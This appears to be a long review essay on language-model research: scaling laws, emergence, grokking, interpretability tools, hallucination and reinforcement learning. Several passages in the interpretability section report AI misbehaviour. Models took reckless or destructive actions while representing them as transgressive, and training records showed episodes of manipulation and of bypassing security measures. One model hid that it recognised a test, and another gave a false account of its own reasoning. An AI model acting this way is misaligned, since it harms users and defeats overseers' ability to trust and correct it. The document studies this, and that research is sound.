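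The text-statistics theory predicts that ten times as much text would reduce the avoidable loss for TinyStories by about 35%, while the softmax theory predicts 54%. Liu and Gore suggest that the text-statistics theory describes early training and the softmax theory late training. The experiments also differed, since Cagnetta and colleagues limited the amount of text but not the model's size or compute. A good test would be to train the same network for a long time on two kinds of text with very different statistics. The softmax theory predicts the same exponent for both. Stories and Wikipedia articles are too similar for this test, because the exponents that the text-statistics theory predicts for them differ by only 0.044, and the Wikipedia exponent has a margin of error of 0.025.

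### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

A model's average loss on new text doesn't show whether it can write a working program or solve a problem. Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. Wei and colleagues collected many examples in 2022. In one, the GPT-3 models scored close to zero on arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then improved sharply.

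In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the scoring had created most of these jumps. An arithmetic answer with one wrong digit got no credit. When they gave partial credit, the same models' scores rose gradually with model size.

Suppose, for example, that a model must get 50 steps in a row right to complete a task, and that each tenfold increase in compute halves its chance of a mistake on any one step.

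| Compute | Mistakes per step | Success on one step | Success on all 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 84% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 8% | 92% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 4% | 96% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 98% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 99% | 61% |

The last column is the third column raised to the power of 50. On a test of 100 such tasks, the first model would almost certainly solve none, the second would probably solve one or two, and the last would solve about 61. Someone who measured single steps in the first three models could have predicted the last model's score, even though the test scores alone might make it look as if the larger models had gained a new ability.

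The jump still matters to users, because a program with one fatal mistake doesn't run. The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects them. If the third model corrected half of its mistakes, its success rate would rise from 13% to 36% without extra training compute.

The way a test is scored can't explain every sudden jump in performance. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 puzzles, each of which asked whether three particular digits in a string of 0s and 1s contained an odd number of 1s. The loss on each puzzle fell suddenly, even though loss reflects partial progress. The average over all 500 fell smoothly because the drops came at different times. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites a similar result for language models, in which splitting the loss by groups of examples revealed breakthroughs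 that the average had hidden. In the Pythia language models, however, Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes. The loss fell sharply on a few tokens, but some of those drops could have been chance, because there was only one model of each size.

In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the philosopher Vladimír Havlík defines emergence differently, as an ability that a whole system gets from its interacting parts and that none of the parts has alone. He thinks the debate about scoring misses this. Large networks have abilities that no single unit has, but that doesn't make the abilities unpredictable or inexplicable. The three-unit networks A and B also had such an ability, and it is easy to follow how they work.

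### Predicting benchmark scores

Attempts to predict benchmark scores have had mixed results. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reviews two studies from 2025. Krajewski and colleagues found that scores often follow simple power laws in compute when developers keep the training recipe the same. Lourie and colleagues found that task performance can be predicted much less reliably than loss.

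Zhang and colleagues tried to predict the best score developers could expect from a given amount of pretraining compute. Using thousands of open models and six benchmarks, they fitted S-shaped curves meant to lie above 98% of the scores. At 10²⁴ operations, the curves reached 83% for following instructions and 54% for the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. They then checked whether curves fitted to older models held for newer ones. On four of the six benchmarks, 96% to 100% of newer models scored below the curve. The mathematics curve kept moving up, and the curve for following instructions also shifted at first.

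This test is fairly lenient, because a curve passes if up to 4% of the newer models score above it, twice the intended share. Across all six benchmarks, the S-shaped curves had an average error of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. The main test also covered only amounts of compute that older models had already used, so it showed how well the curves held up under new training methods, but not whether they could predict the scores of larger models.

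Over longer periods, the best scores for a given model size changed a lot. Zhang and colleagues estimate that between the earliest and latest dates in their data, the best scores for models with 13 billion weights rose from 3% to 94% on the hard MATH problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, one of the four stable benchmarks. Newer models of the same size may have trained on more text, so some of this gain could come from extra pretraining compute. But on mathematics, pretrained models scored well below the best post-trained ones, so a formula based only on pretraining leaves out much of what developers can achieve.

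Reinforcement learning also has scaling curves. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying them (a GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for one hour). They measured the share of new problems that a model solved. This can't go above 100%, so they fitted an S-shaped curve with a ceiling. From the early part of a run, they correctly predicted how the model would perform as the run continued to 100,000 GPU-hours. Some choices in the training recipe changed the ceiling, while others mainly changed how quickly the model approached it, so the recipe that is ahead in a short test may end up behind. However, the new problems were similar to the ones used in training, and a curve fitted to mathematics problems can't be used to predict how much the same training will improve the model's legal advice.

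## How much of the computation inside trained models has been identified

A scaling curve can predict a model's accuracy without describing the steps that lead to its answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want to describe those steps. A mechanistic explanation of a network describes which quantities it computes between input and output, and how it computes each one from earlier ones.

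*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two ways an explanation can be faithful to a network. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate values match too. For example, two three-unit networks, A and B, can both output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. When both inputs are 1, A's first two units both output 1, while B's first two units both output 0. A description of A therefore predicts B's output for every pair of 0s and 1s but gets B's intermediate values wrong.

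An explanation should also be complete, accounting for nearly everything the network does on the task. And its predictions should hold under interventions, in which a researcher changes one part of a running network. For example, if someone forces A's second unit to output 0, A should wrongly answer 1 for the inputs 1 and 1, while the same change to B would leave B's answer at 0.

### A network that adds on a clock

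*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) came close to meeting all these standards for a small transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. This works like arithmetic on a clock with 113 hours, so 70 + 60 is 17 (130 minus 113). The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 70 is one more than 69. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

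The network adds numbers by adding angles. To compute 70 + 60, it first converts each number to an angle, at 14/113 of a turn per unit. Without the whole turns, 70 becomes 242.1° and 60 becomes 156.1°. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which are −0.468 and −0.884 for 70, and −0.914 and 0.405 for 60.

It then combines the two angles with the formulas that schools teach for the cosine and sine of a sum:

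$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta \approx 0.79$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta \approx 0.62$$

These are the cosine and sine of 38.2°. Finally, the network scores each possible answer from 0 to 112 by taking the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and 38.2°. The angle for 17 is 38.2°, so 17 gets the highest possible score, 1.

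However, 25 is at 35.0° and scores 0.998, almost as high. The network distinguishes 25 from 17 by doing the same calculation on four more circles, with 35, 41, 42 and 52 in place of 14, and adding the scores from all five. On the circle for 35, the numbers 17 and 25 are nearly opposite each other. If all five circles count equally, 17 scores 5 in total and 25 scores about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account. Five cosine terms, one for each circle, explained 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million output scores. For 433 of the 512 units in the main layer, a short formula based on a single circle explained over 85% of the unit's variation. When they replaced those units' outputs with the formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and the accuracy stayed the same. Keeping only the terms for the five circles in the output scores reduced the loss by 70%. Removing the ten directions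 in which the main layer holds the cosines and sines made the network perform worse than random guessing.

A programmer could use this description to write an adding network by hand, as Lillicrap and Kording's standard requires. The description isn't quite complete, because 79 units don't fit the formulas well. It also doesn't explain why training produced those five circles. Since 113 is prime, any other spacing would separate the numbers just as well.

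### Why the network generalised so late

The network soon memorised every training sum, but its accuracy on new sums stayed low until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times. Then that accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

From the outside, the network seems to learn the rule suddenly. Nanda and colleagues knew which five circles to look for, so they could check for them in earlier versions of the network. During the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised answers and didn't use the circles. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it gradually came to rely on them for the training sums, but its accuracy on new sums hardly changed. That accuracy jumped only between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as the memorised answers faded. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorised answers,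 which hid the effect of the general method.

The memorised answers faded because of weight decay, a common part of the learning rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Once all the training answers are right, weight decay favours the method that produces them with smaller weights. Memorising takes more weight for every extra sum, whereas the circles need the same amount however many sums there are. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) attributes grokking to this difference.

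Several experiments support the explanation. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks didn't grok without weight decay or something similar, and took much longer to do so when it was weak. With enough training data, the delay before generalising disappeared. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) reports that networks built with less room to memorise generalised sooner. But Nanda and colleagues could not calculate in advance when the jump to generalising would happen.

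*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained a very different kind of network, an image generator, to do modular addition with pictures, and found that it also grokked and used the same trigonometric formulas.

### Why single units are hard to read

Language models are far larger than this network, and their units are harder to interpret. One unit may respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units.

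Suppose a network needs to keep track of whether a text is in French, whether it is about football and whether it is about food, but a layer has only two units. The layer can represent these three features by directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for French, (−0.5, 0.87) for football and (−0.5, −0.87) for food. To check for French, a later layer multiplies the two units' outputs by 1 and 0 and adds the results. The sum is 1 for a French text about neither topic and −0.5 for a non-French text about football, and the later layer can treat any negative sum as zero. If a French text is about football, the two directions add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the checks for French and football each give 0.5. If it is also about food, the three directions cancel out and every check gives zero.

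Superposition therefore works well when few of the concepts occur together. It also makes single units hard to interpret, because the first unit's output changes with all three concepts. Researchers instead look for features, which are directions that each represent one recognisable thing.

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding them. It is a small network that converts a layer's outputs into a much longer list of numbers, then rebuilds the outputs from that list. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt outputs and the use of many non-zero numbers at once. In the example, it would turn the two outputs into a list of three numbers, and a French text would ideally give (1, 0, 0). Anthropic first used the method on a one-layer transformer in October 2023, according to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automatic list of the company's interpretability papers. By May 2024,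 Anthropic had applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how Anthropic tested one of the millions of features it had found in one of its models. The feature was active when text in any of several languages mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the model received pictures of the bridge. It was strongly active only for that bridge, so it didn't represent bridges or landmarks in general. Researchers then fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum. The model steered every conversation towards the bridge, and when asked about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge.

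The last test matters most, because a direction can correlate with a concept even if the rest of the network never uses it. However, features are only the quantities a network works with, and a mechanistic explanation also has to show how one feature leads to another.

### Tracing a single answer

Researchers designed attribution graphs to fill this gap. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They first trained a set of 30 million features to replace the model's units. The replacement doesn't reproduce the model exactly, so they added correction terms for each prompt to make up the difference. They also copied the model's attention pattern without explaining it.

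The researchers used the replacement model to calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They drew the results as a graph, removed the weak connections and grouped features with similar meanings. The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. They tested it by changing the features inside the original model.

In one example, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". The graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so Claude was using a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step method.

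"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that Claude sometimes chooses the last word of a line of poetry before writing the rest. In one couplet, the first line ended in "grab it" and Claude ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". They also activated features for a word of their choice in 25 poems, and Claude ended the line with that word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either Claude doesn't always plan, or the replacement model, the simpler model they used to study Claude, has no features for some of the words.

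To add 36 and 59, Claude used two routes at once. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other worked only with the last digits, and included a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added two numbers, it described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the one. The graph of its computation showed no sign of this method. They suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process. A model can therefore give a plausible but wrong account of its own reasoning.

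The feature that adds 6 and 9 was also active in texts that weren't about arithmetic. One was a citation to volume 36 of an academic journal. Adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, so volume 36 came out in 1995. When the researchers swapped this feature for the one that adds 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998.

### What "about a quarter" means

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate doesn't measure how much of Claude they explained, because they chose the prompts and judged what was satisfying, and they say that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

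The graphs don't explain attention, which is a serious gap. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the opposite of "small", a crucial step seemed to work by changing which tokens the model attended to, and the graph couldn't show it. According to RSS Parrot's list, Anthropic published a method for adding attention to the graphs in July 2025. A week later it published a small example of how replacements of this kind can produce the right outputs through the wrong steps.

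The modular addition network was easier to explain than a language model because it had one task and researchers could test it on every possible input. Nobody can test a language model on every input, so an explanation that works for fifty prompts may fail on the next one. Researchers also have no agreed way to count a language model's behaviours, which makes it hard to say what share of them has been explained. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, July 2026), a survey, concludes that current methods are still far from explaining all of them.

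### Newer tools and release assessments

Since then, researchers have applied interpretability to much more capable models, but mostly with tools that show what a model is representing, not the full procedure it follows. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool, used on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. One copy of the model describes a layer's outputs in ordinary language, and a second copy tries to rebuild the outputs from that description. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt outputs are close to the originals.

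The descriptions are easy to read, but training doesn't directly reward them for being true, and it could produce a private code like one that two people might develop by practising together. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods. While auditing Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model's internal state indicated that it was being tested, although the model hadn't said so.

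Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, and provide a public demonstration on the open model Qwen3.6-27B. The July 2026 paper that introduced the lens reported that Claude has a small set of representations it can report on and reason with, and a much larger amount of automatic processing underneath. If that is right, tools that read out concepts may miss most of what the model computes.

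Interpretability now contributes evidence to decisions about releasing models. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety, for Claude Mythos Preview, which it called its most capable model to date. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a reader's summary of the card, an automated system searched records of the model's training for features active in the top 1% of their range and found episodes of manipulation and of bypassing security measures. Researchers also found that strengthening the model's representations of positive emotions made destructive actions more common, while strengthening those of negative emotions made them less common.

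The June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 describes reckless or destructive actions that the model sometimes took while pursuing a user's goals. Anthropic concluded from its interpretability analyses that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" while it carries them out. This would be hard to learn from the actions alone, since a model that had misunderstood its instructions might do the same things. But a feature for rule-breaking could also be active because the model is processing text about rules. To show that the feature affects the model's decision, researchers have to change it and see whether the model acts differently.

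### Full explanations or useful tools

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether to keep trying for complete explanations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. The team would instead work directly on problems that matter for the safe development of advanced AI, and measure its progress by experiment. Neel Nanda, who worked out how the addition network functions, co-wrote the piece.

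Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar shift, from trying mainly to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully to concentrating on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The Anthropic team has also spent more time investigating incidents in which models took unwanted actions on real computer systems.

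Researchers on the pragmatic side can also point out that full explanations don't scale well. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain a single task in a one-layer network, and their measurements apply only to that task. A practical tool is easier to evaluate. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their method to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and these agents did better than agents with other tools.

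The case for the ambitious programme is that a partial tool can miss anything it wasn't designed to find. A monitor for features associated with deception will not detect deception that the model represents in some other way, but a complete explanation would reveal it. Complete explanations can also make new measurements possible. Researchers could track the hidden progress before grokking only because they already knew about the five circles.

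Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the whole field depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise. They call this the principle of explanatory optimism. The addition network supports it in one very simple case. For frontier models, the evidence so far supports the pragmatic turn more than it supports giving up on fuller explanations. People have already used partial tools to find things they needed to know, and nobody has shown that fuller explanations are impossible.

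### When several explanations fit

Networks can solve the same problem by different methods. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can learn modular addition without using the trigonometric formulas. Researchers can look inside each network to see which method it uses, so this variation isn't a serious objection to mechanistic explanation.

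A more difficult case is when two explanations fit the same network, including its intermediate steps. A sparse autoencoder might describe a layer's outputs for the word "queen" as a feature for women plus a feature for monarchs, or as a single feature for queens. Both can reconstruct the outputs exactly, but the second uses fewer active features, so an autoencoder with enough features will tend to learn it, even if later layers use the woman and monarch features separately.

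Interventions can often show which of two explanations is right. If later layers use a separate feature for monarchs, adding it to the outputs for "man" should make the model behave as if the text had mentioned a king. If two explanations predict the same result for every intervention and every input, we can use either, just as we can give a ship's position by latitude and longitude or by distance and bearing from a port. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has a unique ideal explanation. Even if they are right, a researcher with two good candidates still needs an experiment to choose between them.

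Interventions can mislead too, because networks often have spare routes to the same answer. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) reviews evidence that language models combine many parallel mechanisms that vary in reliability, and that several different combinations may each be enough for a task. Suppose a model can get from Dallas to Austin either through Texas or by a direct association, and either route alone is enough. Removing only one route leaves the answer unchanged, so someone who tested each separately might conclude that neither mattered, even though removing both would make the model fail.

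### Familiar algorithms, new ones and special rules

The procedures that researchers have found vary in how closely they resemble human methods. One is to choose a rhyme first and then write a line that leads to it, which is a familiar strategy among poets. The addition network uses formulas that are centuries old, but people don't normally use them to add whole numbers. Claude adds 36 and 59 by combining a table of one-digit sums, which most schoolchildren also memorise, with a rough estimate that replaces carrying.

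Special rules can apply widely. A table with 100 entries, one for each pair of last digits, gives the last digit of all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and Claude used the same table for journal dates. But Beckmann and Queloz also cite research showing that language models memorise passages word for word, count which words tend to follow each other, and rely on shortcuts that work only some of the time. Models still use these cruder methods alongside the more general ones, and Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms working in parallel for almost every prompt they investigated.

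Nobody knows how much of the computation consists of compact procedures rather than many small rules, and the successful cases are a poor guide. People can read the graph of a short procedure but not the graph of a thousand rules that each contribute a little, and removing weak connections may delete most of those rules. The prompts for which Lindsey and colleagues found no satisfying explanation could therefore be the ones where Claude relies most on large collections of special rules. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that capable networks are more like Go than noughts and crosses, and they may be right about much of the model, even though researchers have found some compact procedures inside it.

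## Whether the models only reproduce statistical patterns in their data

Many critics use the word "only" when they describe what language models do. If most of a model's computation consists of small special rules, as Lillicrap and Kording suspect, these descriptions may be close to right. All four descriptions in the table below are at least partly true, but "only" implies a limit on what models can do, and researchers can test by experiment whether that limit exists.

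| Description | A version that could be false |
|---|---|
| The model only predicts the next token | It fails when the right answer is improbable text |
| It only captures correlations | Counts of which words occur together in the training text are enough to reproduce its predictions |
| It only stores compressed data | Its correct answers are all in the training data, perhaps in other words |
| Reinforcement learning only sharpens abilities it already had | After this training, it solves no problem that it couldn't have solved before with enough attempts |

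### Predicting the next token

Every language model outputs a probability for each possible next token, so the first description is true of its output. But any way of producing text fits that description, because the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that people also produce one word at a time. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) describes a language model as a Markov process, whose next state depends only on its current state, and argues that its "reasoning" is a feature of its output's format. But the current state includes all the text so far. An ordinary chess program follows a logical procedure, and it is also a Markov process if we count everything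 in its memory as its state.

The description of models as reproducing statistical patterns is more informative as a claim about training. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, reasoned that a system trained to predict internet text should do better when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability shouldn't matter. They tested GPT-4 on a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. GPT-4 also did better on common tasks than on rare ones. It correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

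These results are good evidence that next-token prediction affects a model's behaviour, because the researchers predicted them from the training objective. They don't support the stronger claim in the table. GPT-4 reversed lists of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a probable sentence and 53% of the time when it was improbable. A model that could write only probable text would almost never have got the improbable results right.

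Reinforcement learning weakened the effect but didn't remove it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. But it formed acronyms from the second letters of words, a rare task, almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%), though it used far more tokens on the rare version.

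*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) compared newer models on plausible and implausible sentences of increasing complexity. On hard questions about very complex sentences, Claude scored 18% for plausible sentences and 16% for implausible ones without written reasoning. With written reasoning, it scored 59% and 61%. Gemini and DeepSeek, unlike Claude, gained more from reasoning on plausible sentences than on implausible ones.

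Keller and Eisenmann argue that a simple objective does not imply simple processing. Evolution selects only for survival and reproduction, they argue, yet it has produced animals that defend territories and form social bonds. Frontier models also have a second objective, because reinforcement learning can reward a correct final answer even if its wording is improbable.

### Correlations between words

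Guest and colleagues argue that neural networks can only provide correlations. An n-gram model is the clearest example of a system that provides only correlations. To continue "the tired dog", it finds every occurrence of that phrase in the training text and counts how often each word comes next.

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) tested how well such rules match a 160-million-parameter transformer trained on simple children's stories. The rules could use up to seven tokens of context, and could skip a token or allow any token in its place. A prediction after "the tired dog" could therefore draw on sentences about brown dogs and furry dogs. For 78% of the tokens in new stories, the best-matching rule had the same top prediction as the transformer, or 79% with a slightly different way of choosing the best match. For a larger model trained on Wikipedia, the figure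 was 68%.

Nguyen chose the best of 378 rules separately for each token, after seeing the transformer's prediction. A fixed procedure, which always used the longest recent stretch of text also found in the training data, agreed with the transformer only 56.7% of the time. Most of the remaining agreement came from choosing the right rule for each case, and Nguyen doesn't explain how a transformer would do that. Nguyen calls the results a description of the predictions, not an explanation, and thinks the best language models go well beyond rules of this kind.

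There is also too little data to predict text well by counting alone. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man should continue with "his mind". A model that sees only the last two words can't tell the sentences apart, so it will be wrong at least half the time. A longer window fixes this, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 8 × 10³² possible contexts of seven tokens, and nearly all of them are missing from any training text. A good model must therefore make predictions for contexts it has no counts for.

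Transformers can also do the counting themselves, from the text in their prompt. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) gave them samples from artificial languages. A large transformer's predictions were closer to those of a model that counted three-word sequences in the prompt than to the true probabilities. The distances were 0.21 and 0.36, on a scale from 0 (identical predictions) to 1 (no overlap). This supports the view that transformers rely on word counts, but because the counts came from the prompt, the network must have learned a procedure for collecting and using them.

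The network that learned to add on a clock is a clearer exception. It used trigonometry to correctly add pairs of numbers that never occurred together in its training data. Calling this only a correlation between sums and answers would make the term broad enough to cover a pocket calculator's arithmetic too.

### Compressed data and invented birthdays

In 2023, the writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry, compressed image of the web. He noted that the best way to compress a file of a million sums is probably to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program. That program could do sums that weren't in the file. A model can therefore be a compressed version of its data and still have learned a general procedure, unless it answers correctly only when the answer is already in the data.

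False answers are a useful test of whether models only reproduce statistical patterns in their data. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

Kalai and colleagues trace such errors, known as hallucinations, to a simpler task. Suppose a program must sort statements into valid ones and errors, half of each, with the errors picked at random from all plausible falsehoods. A language model can do this if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible falsehoods. They proved that

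$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is false, err_class is the share of statements it sorts wrongly, and |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The factor of 2 arises because valid and false statements each make up half of the sorting task. The last term, δ, is the difference between the model's total probability for the statements it counts as valid and their total probability in the training data. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because otherwise the model could lower its loss by rescaling those probabilities.

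A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". With questions included, the middle term becomes 2/364, or about half a percentage point. If the model misclassifies 15% of statements and δ is one percentage point, at least 28% of its answers will be false.

A model can't tell correct birthdays from incorrect ones if they never occurred in its training data, because no pattern connects people's names to their birthdays. Alan Turing found that the share of observations that have occurred exactly once is roughly the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of questions will be about people whose birthday doesn't appear at all. A pretrained model should then get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem guarantees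 an error rate of at least 18% for a perfectly calibrated model trained on 100 million examples.

The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors, and it applies to any model fitted to the distribution of text, not just to transformers or next-token predictors. It explains why a common kind of mistake happens and gives a minimum rate for it, but it doesn't predict which date a model will invent. Other mistakes have other causes, such as when DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", partly because it receives the word as four tokens rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got the count right by spelling the word out.

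Hallucinations are evidence against the idea that a model only stores data. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. A language model gives some probability to plausible statements that were not in its training data, so it can write new sentences, whether true or false.

The theorem applies to pretrained models, so it doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable after post-training. Kalai and colleagues attribute its persistence partly to how benchmarks are scored. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing could raise a model's score but not lower it. They suggest taking off points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90%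 likely to be right.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Reinforcement learning with a checking program can only reward successes that occur. If a model's attempts at a problem all fail, they all get the same score, so training cannot favour any of them. This is a reason to suspect that such training only makes existing abilities more reliable.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models with 7 to 32 billion weights before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. They gave the models many attempts at each problem and measured pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens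 or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-weight model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

Two invented problems show how this can happen. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹²⁸.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Easier problem, one attempt | 20% | 90% |
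| Harder problem, one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average, one attempt | 11% | 45% |
| Average, 128 attempts | 96% | 50% |

Training here makes the model four times as accurate on a single attempt, but it also removes the rare successes on the harder problem.

The original models could have reached some correct answers through wrong arguments, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. The original model had solved 25 of the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions, and it had produced at least one sound argument for 24 of them. They also found that training a small model on a stronger model's written solutions, unlike reinforcement learning, expanded the range of problems it could solve.

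Researchers at NVIDIA replied in *ProRL* (2025) that most reinforcement learning runs had been too short and narrow. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some tasks the original had failed in every attempt, and it improved most where the original was weakest. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard training gives a model no learning signal on problems it can't yet solve, and that a suitable sequence of problems can provide one.

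*What Broke & Why* (2026) supports the opposite view, concluding flatly that reinforcement learning doesn't expand a model's abilities. In its test of a 14-billion-weight model, training raised the score for one attempt by 2.1 points but lowered the score for 64 attempts from 0.667 to 0.633. The 64-attempt scores match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the drop may come from a single problem.

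Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested the idea of sharpening more literally, by making a small model's likely responses even likelier. If two responses have probabilities of 60% and 40%, for example, raising both to the fourth power and rescaling gives 84% and 16%. Reinforcement learning had raised the model's score from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Sharpening the original model's probabilities didn't help on these problems, although it helped a little on easier ones.

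They then let the original model write the solutions but replaced its token whenever the trained model preferred a different one. Replacing about 4% of the tokens raised the score to 18.4%, an increase equal to 90.5% of the gain from training. Making the original model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, was enough to produce 35% of the gain. These results suggest that the original model already had most of the necessary skills, but that training taught it to make certain choices it wouldn't usually have made.

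For small open models trained in the usual way, the evidence in late 2026 still mostly favours Yue and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning doesn't add abilities. The general claim that it can't add them has much less support. Programs have used reinforcement learning to surpass people at Go, and the longer training runs are also counterexamples if their results hold up. Outsiders can't compare the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with their pretrained versions, because the companies don't release those versions.

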